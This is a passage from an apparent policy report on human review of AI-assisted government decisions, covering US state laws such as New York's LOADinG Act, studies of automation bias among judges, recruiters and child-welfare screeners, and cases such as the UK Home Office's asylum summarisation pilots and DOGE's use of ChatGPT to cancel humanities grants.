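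The complaint about responsibility is convincing, because a duty to review does not give an official with 48 seconds per file any more control. The case for reviewing every approval is weaker, because delaying every correct approval can harm families, as wrong approvals can. More review would also preserve more jobs, so it is difficult to separate the coalition's concern for applicants from its members' interests.

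Both policy committees approved the bill with no votes against. The appropriations committee then held it on 14 May 2026, and it went no further. The technology department had estimated its costs at $574,000 a year. The Department of General Services had asked for 31 permanent posts, at $5.28 million a year, for its small-business certification office. If that estimate was realistic, the safeguards could have required more staff in that office than automation saved, but departments have a reason to ask for generous funding. The bill's published history does not show whether the committee acted because of cost, union opposition or something else.

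### New York's four enactments

New York passed a law with human-review requirements and then repealed those requirements twice. The Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-Making in Government Act, or LOADinG Act, began in 2023 as a bill about AI governance. Its sponsor added job protections in June 2024, three days before both houses passed it, according to the Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act and three later acts amending it.

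| Signed | Human review | Ban on transferring duties to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2024 | Required for using or buying certain systems, from December 2025 | Existing and future duties of state employees, from December 2025 |
| 14 February 2025 | Repealed | Existing duties of state employees only, from 1 July 2025 |
| 19 December 2025 | Included only in rules on impact assessments, from December 2026 | Extended to schools and public universities |
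| 13 February 2026 | Repealed | Extended to counties, cities, towns and villages, with expiry on 1 July 2028 |

The first version of the New York State Assembly's *Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-Making in Government Act* (2024) barred state agencies from using an automated system to help deliver state benefits without "continued and operational meaningful human review". The same condition applied to systems that would materially affect people's rights, civil liberties, safety or welfare. Reviewers had to understand the system and have authority to change its results. Agencies also had to assess their systems for bias at least every two years and stop using any that produced discriminatory outcomes.

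Even this version might not have required a person to examine every case. It defined human review as oversight and control of the automated decision-making *process*, so an agency could have argued that it needed only a trained supervisor with the power to intervene, which Baum and Laux would call a switch rather than a gate.

The February 2025 act removed the human-review condition and the impact assessments ten months before they were due to start. The remaining governance rules were a public inventory of AI systems and a duty to disclose software used for employment decisions, such as hiring and discipline. The act also moved the job protections into the Civil Service Law. The New York State Senate's published text shows the deleted passages in brackets next to the new ones.

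The December 2025 act restored less than it seemed to. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2025) required impact assessments for tools that the previous section "permitted" with meaningful human review. But that section only required agencies to publish a list of their tools, and did not make human review a condition for using them. The act's new rules for school districts also contained a drafting error. They protected the duties of *state* employees from transfer to AI, instead of the duties of the districts' own staff.

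The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2026) corrected that error and again repealed the rules on human review and impact assessments, ten months before they were due to start. Hochul signed it on 13 February 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY S08831* (2026). The human-review rules therefore never applied to any agency, while the job protections took effect and expanded to cover most public employers in the state.

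The reasons for this result are uncertain. New York governors often sign a bill after privately agreeing on changes with legislative leaders, and the legislature then passes those changes as a separate act. The Manhattan Institute says Hochul has done this with roughly one in seven bills. The sponsor's memo for the first amendment described some of the original provisions as unnecessarily burdensome, but the negotiations left little public record. There is no evidence that the unions asked for the repeal of human review.

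Some published accounts of the law are wrong or out of date. In June 2025, the teachers' union New York State United Teachers (2025) wrote that the February amendment required continued human review, but the amendment had deleted that requirement. Public.Law's *N.Y. Education Law Section 115* reproduces job protections for public universities that the 2026 act repealed and replaced elsewhere. An agency should check the latest act as well as any summary or online copy of the code.

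### A line drawn around tasks

Whether a ban on transferring duties applies depends on who does a task now, not on who makes the final decision. Suppose clerks at a county housing office read applicants' letters and summarise them for a caseworker, who then decides. A ban on AI final decisions would allow software to write the summaries. New York's ban on transferring duties probably would not, because the clerks already have this duty. This would be so even if they kept their jobs, hours and pay, because the ban on displacing employees is separate.

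A neighbouring county that has never summarised letters could probably buy the same software, since it has no existing duty to transfer. A new benefits programme might also be able to use AI from the start, even for final decisions, because the legislature dropped the rule about future duties. Other laws might still require a human. Under the job-protection law, two applicants with identical letters could have their cases handled differently because their counties used to organise the work differently.

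New York's LOADinG Act covers an AI system if its use would control, materially affect or "meaningfully influence" activities that affect the public's safety, welfare or rights. Other laws use similarly broad language to protect applicants, but in the LOADinG Act it now mainly protects employees. The Act's definition excludes basic automation and fixed rules, so software like Robodebt's could take over a clerk's work without breaking this part of the law.

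A limit on transferring duties to AI can still help applicants because it covers sorting, gathering evidence and drafting, which a ban on AI final decisions usually does not cover. A clerk who reads the original letter might notice something that a summary would leave out. But the limit protects routine sorting as much as a judgment about someone's home, and it does not give applicants a right to a review or an explanation.

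The statute also leaves unclear when a duty has been transferred, because it doesn't define "transfer" or "duties". If a clerk asks software to draft a summary and spends ten minutes correcting it, she still produces the summary but no longer writes it from scratch. According to the Manhattan Institute, no court or agency has interpreted these terms.

### The unions' case and the Manhattan Institute's

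The unions make two arguments that are easy to confuse, one for human decision-making and one for job protection. New York State United Teachers argues that human decision-making should take precedence when decisions can alter people's lives, and that public employees prevent AI from becoming the sole decision-maker. CSEA, which represents many local government workers, describes the law mainly as protection against losing jobs and duties in *Protecting Local Government Employees from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Empire Center, which criticised the original act, quotes a union officer who told lawmakers, "We need to protect workers from losing their jobs to AI systems."

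Protecting jobs is a legitimate aim for a union, and it can support good decisions. An agency that dismisses its experienced staff may have nobody left who can recognise a mistake or run a process manually. Michigan's job cuts around the launch of MiDAS carried that risk. But keeping a clerk employed does not ensure that she reviews the software's results. To require that review, New York would need something like the human-review rules it repealed.

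The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that the limits on transferring duties prevent agencies from using AI where it is most valuable. Governments save time by moving routine work such as intake, drafting and triage to software, and employees often already do this work. The institute expects agencies to interpret the law cautiously, because a manager who guesses wrong may face a union complaint, while the benefits of faster service are spread across the public. It also argues that minimum protections set by statute give unions more power than a contract does, since an employer cannot bargain them away.

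The argument about reassigning work is strong. A clerk might prefer to spend ten hours a week interviewing applicants instead of typing summaries, and the applicants might benefit too. Read literally, the law would prevent that change even if she lost nothing.

The institute's evidence on productivity is less persuasive. It cites a study in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of more than 5,000 customer-support agents by 14% on average, and a UK trial in which 20,000 civil servants reported saving 26 minutes a day with a similar tool. In both cases people used AI to help with their own work, which New York's law may still allow, so these figures don't measure how much the state loses by limiting the transfer of duties.

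The law's practical effect is also still unknown. The institute searched court and labour-board decisions and other public materials and found no formal dispute under the act, though it notes that complaints can take a year or more to become public. Its main example is a September 2025 complaint that the Nassau County District Attorney's Office had reduced employees' overtime by using automated systems for case-input work. That complaint relied on collective-bargaining law and the union's contract because the act did not yet cover county employees.

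A legislature could protect staff while still letting agencies change how work is divided. It could prohibit dismissals and pay cuts caused by AI, require agencies to negotiate before they reassign tasks, and regulate human review in a separate law that applicants could invoke. Unions might reasonably object that staff who gradually lose duties will eventually lose their jobs. But a limit based on job losses would at least allow a clerk to move from typing summaries to interviewing people.

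California's legislature took another approach to protecting workers in 2026, when it passed SB 947. The bill would bar employers from relying solely on automated systems to fire or discipline workers, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026). It would also require human oversight and verification when employers use such systems to help make these decisions.

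SB 947 would probably cover public employers. The committee analysis of SB 1248 describes it as substantially similar to SB 7, a vetoed 2025 bill that included state and local government in its definition of an employer. Whether SB 947 applies to a public employer depends on the definition in its final text and on whether the bill has become law. It would protect a caseworker whom her agency wants to dismiss, but not an applicant whose benefits she refuses.

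### Six other states

Other states' laws focus more on the people agencies make decisions about. Arkansas comes closest to a general ban on AI final decisions. A 2025 law, in force since that August, requires public bodies to adopt AI policies under which a human employee makes the final decision, whatever the software recommends.

Montana's law, in force since October 2025, requires a person in an appropriate position to review AI recommendations and decisions that could affect someone's rights, duties or privileges. The reviewer must be able to reject or change them. New Hampshire's 2024 law mostly bans particular uses of AI, such as unlawful discrimination and certain kinds of biometric surveillance, but it also requires a responsible person to review certain AI recommendations and decisions.

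Kentucky relies more on disclosure. Since March 2025, its agencies have had to tell the public when AI makes or helps inform a decision about a person or business, even if an official signs the decision. But an applicant who learns that AI played a part still needs a way to challenge the result.

Texas and Maryland regulate some AI systems more strictly than others. A Texas law in force since September 2025 applies these stricter rules to systems meant to make important decisions alone or to be a "controlling factor" in them. Maryland's law, in force since July 2024, requires agencies to list and assess high-risk systems and leaves much of the definition of "high-risk" to the state's technology department. That makes the definition easier to update but also lets officials narrow the law's coverage without a legislative vote.

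These laws would apply differently to the housing office whose software awards 20 of an applicant's 100 points. In Arkansas, the office could comply by having an officer decide. Montana would also require that officer to review the software's recommendation, and Kentucky would require the office to disclose that it used AI. In Texas, lawyers could dispute whether the 20 points were a controlling factor, even for the woman who needed ten of them to qualify.

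## What officials do with AI advice

The laws in Arkansas and Montana help applicants only if the person making or reviewing a decision notices when the software is wrong. Researchers have tested this with recruiters, lenders, judges, civil servants and child-welfare staff. They found that some people follow bad advice (*automation bias*), while others ignore advice that is better than their own judgment (*algorithm aversion*). People may also accept advice mainly when it fits a stereotype they already hold (*selective adherence*).

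### Recruiters and lenders with a discriminatory AI

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants were not chosen as public officials, but the researchers wanted to know whether the kind of human oversight the AI Act requires would prevent discrimination.

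The researchers first asked 528 other people to do sums for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to repay. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of these "applicants" and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. They knew each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and they earned more if the person they chose did more sums or repaid more money. About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest got advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans, and the researchers warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

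Despite this warning, the professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, though they did not follow either very much. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Lenders and recruiters would have earned more by following the AI's advice. Lenders who decided alone got back an average of 109 points for every 100 they lent, and those with an AI did no better. If they had always followed the generic AI, they would have got back 120. Recruiters with the generic AI hired people who did 60 sums on average, while the applicants it recommended did 65. The AI's advantage may be exaggerated, because the researchers trained the models on the same 528 people they later assessed.

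The advice still affected who got chosen. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues on the same experiment, reports that the generic AI turned this into discrimination against women. The full report is more cautious, describing a smaller bias against men overall and a bias against women among male professionals. In both accounts, Italians did worse when professionals used the generic AI. The fair AI reduced the gender bias but did not stop German professionals from favouring Germans.

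A weak influence can do a lot of harm if it always pushes in the same direction. Suppose an AI recommends the man in each of 10,000 pairs of one man and one woman, and reviewers would otherwise choose men and women equally often. If they follow the AI 55% of the time, they choose 4,500 women, 500 fewer than they would have chosen without it. Yet a reviewer who rejects the AI's advice in 45% of her cases looks very independent.

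This may explain why two statements in the Joint Research Centre's own summaries sound so different, though both are true. EU Policy Lab (2024), the unit that ran the study, wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Its *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) emphasised that overseers were just as likely to follow an AI that was not programmed for fairness as one that was.

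The evidence for selective adherence is weaker. The conference paper concludes that professionals followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences. But in its results, their stated preferences affected their choices about equally whether they had the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI.

The professionals also had little insight into their own behaviour. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to follow it than those who said they had not, and users of the generic AI and the fair AI rated their systems equally fair. A regulator will therefore learn little by asking officials how much they depend on a system. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, Gaudeul and colleagues heard that people generally put their employer's perspective first. Interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had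 been right.

People followed biased advice much more closely in a hiring experiment at the University of Washington. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, and names and affiliations signalled their race. The researchers simulated AI advice with no, moderate or severe racial bias. Kyra Wilson and colleagues reported in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), their paper on the experiment, that participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates without AI, but favoured the same group as the biased AI up to 90% of the time.

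The task probably explains much of the difference between 55% and 90%. The Washington candidates were equally qualified, so participants had no good reason to reject the advice. The European professionals compared applicants who differed in several ways, and had just written down what they were looking for. An official who must choose between two families with the same need is closer to the Washington participants.

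### A judge with and without a risk score

Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran an experiment on real bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. After an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person on a signature alone or require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation for one of the two options. The researchers gave the judge this recommendation in a random half of cases.

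The researchers randomised which cases came with a recommendation because the judge's decisions limit which outcomes can be observed. If the judge requires bail, nobody finds out how that person would have behaved after release on a signature. In a commentary on the study, *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D’Amour (2025) calls this the *selective labels problem*. Randomising made the two sets of arrested people comparable, so the researchers could estimate how the recommendation changed the judge's error rate, even though they could not measure the error rate itself.

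Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from the trial. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge had not seen it and 75.5% when the judge had. Seeing the recommendation did not significantly reduce the judge's mistakes, overall or for any group the researchers examined.

An auditor looking only at the trial's totals could easily miss the influence of the advice. The judge required cash bail in about 25% of cases whether or not he or she saw the recommendation, but seeing it changed who had to pay. When the PSA recommended bail, the judge required it in 43% of cases without seeing the advice and in 52% after seeing it. When the PSA recommended release on a signature, the judge required bail in 15% of cases without the advice and in 11% with it.

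The PSA score did not improve the judge's decisions, but a court that followed it automatically would have imposed unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. The PSA recommended bail in about 36% of cases. The comparison also depends on how one weighs unnecessary bail against releasing someone who then misses a court date. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge alone was preferable if the unnecessary bail order was at least 1.63 times as bad. They used interim data to illustrate their method, so the trial's final results could differ.

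Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk scores in criminal courts and concluded that the scores have had at most modest effects. They saw no sign that judges rely on them too much. They write that judges who saw the PSA's advice followed it 70% of the time, but the trial's figure is 75.5%, and 70% is how often the judge agreed with the advice without seeing it. Most of the agreement would therefore have occurred anyway, and seeing the advice raised it by 5.6 percentage points.

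Judges who override a risk score do not necessarily improve on it. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) studied Virginia, where judges receive a risk score for sentencing, and found that judges departed from its advice often, and increasingly over time. These departures were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think may reflect bias. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied 62 bail judges elsewhere and found that about 90% of them made worse decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it. The better judges seemed to use relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. The others were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which predicted little about those defendants' behaviour.

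Benefits officers may not resist advice the way judges do. Judges are independent, and nobody measures them by how many files they close in a day.

### Crowd workers and Dutch civil servants

In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online workers to predict how defendants would behave if released before trial. Workers who saw a risk score made better predictions than those who did not, but worse ones than the score alone. They could not judge how accurate the score or their own predictions were. The score also tended to raise their estimates of risk for Black defendants and lower them for white defendants. The workers were ordinary people with a short description of each case, so the experiment is better evidence about how people combine information than about how courts work.

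Across three Dutch experiments, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) asked civil servants and members of the public to make decisions about the contracts of fictional teachers. Participants received a prediction of each teacher's performance from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that could contradict it.

The first experiment, with 605 people, found no automation bias (a greater tendency to follow the algorithm than the expert). The second, with 904 people, also found no automation bias, but it did find selective adherence. Participants were more likely to accept a negative prediction about a teacher if the teacher was from an ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither effect. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers suggested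 had made civil servants more alert to discrimination.

These results are less reassuring than they first appear. The experiments measured automation bias as how much more people trusted an algorithm than a human expert. Someone who accepted bad advice equally from both would show no automation bias by this measure, but would still miss the error. The effect of the scandal may also fade as staff are replaced.

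### Child-welfare staff who resisted wrong scores

The best evidence that staff can notice a wrong score comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where call screeners see a family's score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool when they decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For some time after the tool was introduced, a technical fault caused it to show wrong scores in some cases. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) later calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the screeners' decisions.

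The screeners had changed their decisions after they received the tool, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the fault, and nobody had asked them to look for errors.

One reason may be that the screeners had their own evidence. They had heard or read the allegation, which the tool did not use, and could look up the family's records. A very low score for a family with a long history of serious reports would have looked strange. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment knew only the same six facts as the AI, so they had little basis for correcting it. The Allegheny screeners had also learned to assess calls before the tool existed.

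The kind of error probably mattered too. A technical fault can produce a score that clearly conflicts with the file. If a model slightly overestimates the risk for poor families every time, each score can look plausible, and a screener who also overestimates that risk will see nothing wrong. The study also judged errors against the score the tool should have displayed, so it did not establish whether that score was right about the child.

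A later study gives some reason to think that the staff could correct more than technical faults. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) analysed four years of decisions in Allegheny and found that call screeners reduced the gap between Black and white children's rates of referral for investigation. The gap was 9% after the screeners' decisions, compared with 20% if they had followed the algorithm alone. In interviews, screeners said they considered the whole situation and adjusted for the tool's limits. The findings on accuracy were more mixed, so the smaller gap does not prove that each correction was right.

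An agency can make some of these conditions more likely through design. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, 30 pharmacists checked medicines with one of two AI systems. Bad advice made them less accurate when the AI didn't show its uncertainty. Showing uncertainty protected them against bad advice to approve the wrong medicine. This was a small laboratory study, but the idea would be easy to test with eligibility officers.

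Other designs may gradually make staff less careful. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) draws on his own experiments to argue that people rely more over time on systems that give direct answers, and then miss even obvious errors. He gives no figures in the article, and the Virginia judges came to rely less on the scores over time. But a judge can easily ignore a score he dislikes, while a caseworker with a daily target saves time whenever she accepts the answer.

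How an agency organises its work therefore matters as much as how the AI's advice appears on screen. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that automation bias also has individual, motivational and organisational causes, while the Act makes the company that provides the system responsible for making overseers aware of the bias. An on-screen warning does not address organisational causes such as an official's caseload.

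### What review costs and what an override rate shows

Review time is one of the easiest conditions to quantify. Suppose software recommends ending benefits for 10,000 people and is wrong about 10% of them. Without review, 1,000 people would wrongly lose their benefits. If reviewers spend 20 minutes on each file and catch 70% of the errors, the review takes 3,333 hours and 300 people still wrongly lose their benefits. If they spend two minutes and catch 10%, the review takes only 333 hours but 900 people wrongly lose their benefits, and either review would satisfy a rule that only requires a human to decide.

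The extra 3,000 hours prevent 600 wrongful terminations, or one for every five extra hours. Many people would consider this a good use of public money if the alternative is a family without food. But an agency that measures its staff by errors caught per hour would prefer the hasty review, which catches 0.30 an hour, to the careful one, which catches 0.21. The detection rates are invented for this example. More time also would not help a reviewer whose file contains nothing to contradict the software.

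Outsiders often try to judge a review by its *override rate*, the share of cases in which the human departs from the software. Official figures indicated that advisers in Poland's job centres changed the software's category in only about 0.6% of cases. This rate alone is not enough to conclude that they were approving the software's choices without checking them.

Suppose the software is wrong in a share *q* of cases. Reviewers detect a share *d* of these errors and mistakenly reverse a share *r* of the correct results. The override rate is then

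*qd* + (1 − *q*)*r*

The first part is the errors that reviewers corrected, and the second is the correct results that they made wrong. An outsider usually sees only the sum, and very different reviews can produce similar sums, as these four examples with 10,000 files show.

| Review | *q* | *d* | *r* | Override rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with poor software | 10% | 70% | 0% | 7% | 300 |
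| Hasty, with poor software | 10% | 10% | 0% | 1% | 900 |
| Careful, with good software | 1% | 70% | 0% | 0.7% | 30 |
| Random reversals, with poor software | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 900 |

Careful reviewers with good software override it less often than hasty reviewers with poor software. Reviewers who reverse one result in ten at random have the highest override rate, but they leave 900 wrongful terminations in place and cancel 900 correct ones. A minimum override rate would therefore be a bad rule, because staff could meet it without reading anything.

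If Poland's advisers made no mistaken reversals, a reversal rate of 0.6% could mean that the software was wrong in 1% of cases and they caught 60% of its errors, or that it was wrong in 10% of cases and they caught 6%. The rate alone doesn't show which explanation is right, but research on the advisers' work found heavy workloads, which make the second more plausible. Advisers could also influence the category through the answers they entered before the software calculated it, which a count of reversals would miss.

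Auditors can tell the reviews in the table apart by checking approved files. In 500 randomly chosen approvals, they would expect to find about 45 errors if the reviewers were hasty and had poor software, 16 if the reviewers were careful and had the same software, and one or two if the reviewers were careful and had good software. The auditors would need to know the right answer in each case. This is feasible for an income limit, but Laux and Ruschemeier point out that for many decisions it is hard or impossible to say what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. One such decision is which category an unemployed person belongs in.

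### Green's case against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. Some forbid decisions by software alone, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and others require meaningful human involvement. Green argued that all of them assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, though the evidence suggests they usually cannot.

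Second, he argues that such policies can make things worse. An agency might hesitate to buy a risk score that is often wrong or unfair, but a promise that a human will check every result makes it seem acceptable. If the score then causes harm, the vendor can blame the official who was supposed to catch the mistake, and the agency can say that it followed the rules. The policy gives the public a false sense of security and draws attention away from whether the agency should have used the algorithm at all.

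Green would replace this reliance on individual officials with what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use for that decision and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

The Allegheny studies are the most direct reply to Green's claim about human ability, because they show that experienced staff with their own evidence can resist some wrong scores. This limits his argument but does not defeat it, since he proposes that agencies show exactly this. Allegheny might be able to, but an agency whose staff see only a score and a button probably could not.

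Another reply is that the proposal holds software to a higher standard than people. Officials made mistakes before they had AI, and nobody asked for experimental evidence that their supervisors noticed. If an agency's staff wrongly refuse 12% of applicants without software and 8% with it, requiring proof of oversight could delay that improvement. This argument is fair for systems that have been tested against existing practice. It is less helpful to an agency that has never measured its own error rate, because that agency cannot know whether its new software is an improvement.

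Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, point out that people in these systems do more than correct errors. An official can also give reasons, take responsibility, slow a process down or treat the applicant with respect. Someone who loses her benefits may reasonably want a person to hear her, even if that person notices no more mistakes than a machine would. Crootof and her co-authors think lawmakers should specify which of these roles the human should fill. This would also answer part of Green's complaint, because an agency that employs an official to listen could not claim that the official protects applicants from a faulty score.

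An agency could meet Green's demand for evidence fairly cheaply by testing whether staff catch planted errors. Suppose it plants errors in 50 of 200 old files with known answers, and staff find 35 of them under the normal time limit. Their estimated detection rate would be 70%, with a likely range of about 57% to 83%, which is precise enough to distinguish a careful review from one that catches 10%. The agency could use the 150 correct files to measure how often staff reverse good results. People try harder when they know they are being tested, so the agency should repeat the test later with errors hidden in the ordinary queue, and correct those files before any decision takes effect.

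Public approval is the more doubtful part of Green's proposal. A hearing on a childcare fraud model might attract the families it would affect, but few people would attend one on a tool that checks addresses. If every tool needed a vote, officials and politicians might approve most of them without reading the evidence. It would make more sense to require public approval only for systems that can take away someone's home, income or freedom, and to require the detection test for any tool whose safety depends on a person noticing its mistakes.

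## AI that summarises, drafts and acts

An agency can test its officials by putting a wrong score into a file and counting how many of them notice it. This is harder to do with a summary, because a summary can mislead even when every sentence in it is true. For example, an applicant might describe two arrests in her interview and the summary might include only one. An official who reads only the summary has no reason to look for the other arrest.

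Rules written for scores depend on an output that an official can accept or reject, like the "simplified output" in California's inventory law. An official doesn't override a summary, but reaches her own conclusion from facts that software selected. A draft can contain good reasons that nobody weighed. An AI agent may produce nothing that looks like advice. It sends a request, waits, updates a record and moves to the next file, and each step looks like clerical work.

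### Summaries of asylum interviews

The UK Home Office piloted two AI tools for asylum caseworkers between May and December 2024. Asylum Case Summarisation uses a language model to summarise the transcript of an applicant's interview, which can exceed 50 pages. Asylum Policy Search finds and summarises the department's notes on conditions in the applicant's country. The department's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compared caseworkers who used each tool with those who did not.

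The summarisation pilot ran for two eight-week periods, with 60 users in the first, 45 in the second and 15 people in the comparison group each time. Participants logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. Users reviewed a transcript 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. In the policy search pilot, 50 users logged 270 cases and a comparison group of 30 logged 214. The users saved 37 minutes per case, 12 before the interview and 25 while writing the decision.

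Technical specialists checked every interview summary before a caseworker could use it, and they removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Their checks make the other results hard to apply to everyday use. The 23-minute figure counts only the caseworker's time, not the specialists'. Without the specialists, about 90 of every 1,000 summaries would be faulty at the same error rate, and only the caseworker could catch them.

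Users had doubts even with the faulty summaries removed. In the survey, which only 26 people answered, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information, and 23% were not fully confident in it. Six people answered the survey after the second period, too few for the Home Office to use the results.

The evaluation found no effect on the quality of decisions. Reviewers checked a sample of decisions from each group and upheld a similar proportion, but the Home Office published neither the sample sizes nor the proportions. None of the 11 caseworkers it interviewed felt that the summary had influenced their decisions. People are poor judges of what influences them, as the experiment with recruiters and lenders found, and a tool that cuts reading time by a third has probably changed how caseworkers read. The Home Office acknowledges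 that the pilots were small, relied on self-reported data and took place in units chosen for their availability. It found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but had too few cases to test other groups fully.

A missing fact can do particular damage in an asylum claim, because officials often judge an applicant's honesty by comparing her accounts. If the summary omits the second arrest and she mentions it again in a later statement, the caseworker may think she has just invented it. The transcript would prove otherwise, but the designers left references to it out of the summaries to keep the pilot technically simple. Some caseworkers said they saved little time as a result.

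It is unclear how quickly the summarisation tool went into general use. In January, Alsherif (2026) wrote in *Saving time, risking lives*, for the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, that the Home Office would roll the tool out that month and that caseworkers were already using the policy search. But on 24 March, in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, the Home Office minister Alex Norris (2026) still described both tools as piloted. When an MP asked a month later how the department was monitoring their early use, Norris replied in part that caseworkers cannot use the summarisation tool to decide a claim.

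Lawyers working with Open Rights Group concluded that this description understates what the tools do. Their legal opinion, as reported by the immigration law website EIN, is that both tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider" and do not simply organise existing information. The group believes the opinion opens the way to legal challenges. The Home Office can reasonably reply that a caseworker still has the transcript and must justify the decision. But applicants would find it difficult to test that reply because, according to SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system*, the department does not tell them when it uses the tools in their cases.

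Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) adds that summarising interviews with people whose first language is not English creates further risks of misinterpretation. Computing reported that the legal campaign group Foxglove asked the Home Office to halt the rollout and requested its equality impact assessment, which the department declined to release. In June, Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) called for independent review of published findings and comprehensive guidance for caseworkers. Such a review could at least show how many faulty summaries caseworkers catch when no specialist has checked them first.

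### Reasons written by a chatbot

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research and education. The grants were worth over $100 million. Two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which the Trump administration had set up to cut spending, had given ChatGPT short descriptions of grants and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). They combined its answers and brief explanations with ratings by NEH staff, and used the lists this produced to choose which grants to cancel.

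Some of the explanations made little sense. ChatGPT classed a project to digitise old books with movable flaps as DEI because it promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts". Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, later agreed that this mischaracterised the grant. Nobody had told him that a chatbot wrote the explanations. He asked DOGE to spare some grants, but its staff refused and sent the termination letters with his name typed at the bottom.

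In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, McMahon (2026), a federal judge in New York, called McDonald's name on the letters "simply a fig leaf". She ruled that DOGE had made the decisions without any legal authority, and that the cancellations violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection. Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, explains that the court rejected the government's attempt to distance itself from ChatGPT's answers because DOGE chose the tool, wrote the question and adopted the results.

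A ban on AI final decisions would probably not have stopped the cancellations, because people set the criterion, overruled McDonald and sent the letters. The judge instead asked who had really controlled the outcome, a question the Canadian court did not pursue in the visa case involving Chinook. She could answer it only because she had the evidence. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which disclosed the use of AI, and produced about 3,700 more after she ordered it to complete the record. Someone who loses a housing benefit is unlikely to get that much disclosure.

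### Drafting regulations

A ban on AI final decisions would not normally cover drafting a regulation, because a regulation does not settle anyone's case. But a regulation sets the terms for every case decided under it. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation (DOT) planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini. A staff member briefed on the matter said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

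According to *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026), officials apparently expected AI to do 80 to 90% of the work. The department's general counsel reportedly said that getting a draft from Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes, and that "we want good enough".

Speed creates a legal problem because US agencies have to justify their rules. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency must generally publish a proposal, consider public comments and explain its final choice in detail. A court can set aside an arbitrary rule, and it judges the rule by the reasons the agency gave when it acted, not by reasons the agency thought of later.

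Suppose an agency proposes that haulage firms inspect their brakes every 90 days, and a firm asks in its comment why the interval is not 120. If engineers chose 90 after comparing crash data, the agency can produce the comparison. If Gemini suggested 90 and an official saw nothing wrong with it, the agency has no such record. Gemini could probably produce a fluent justification if asked, but it would not explain why the agency chose 90, and it might cite a study that does not exist.

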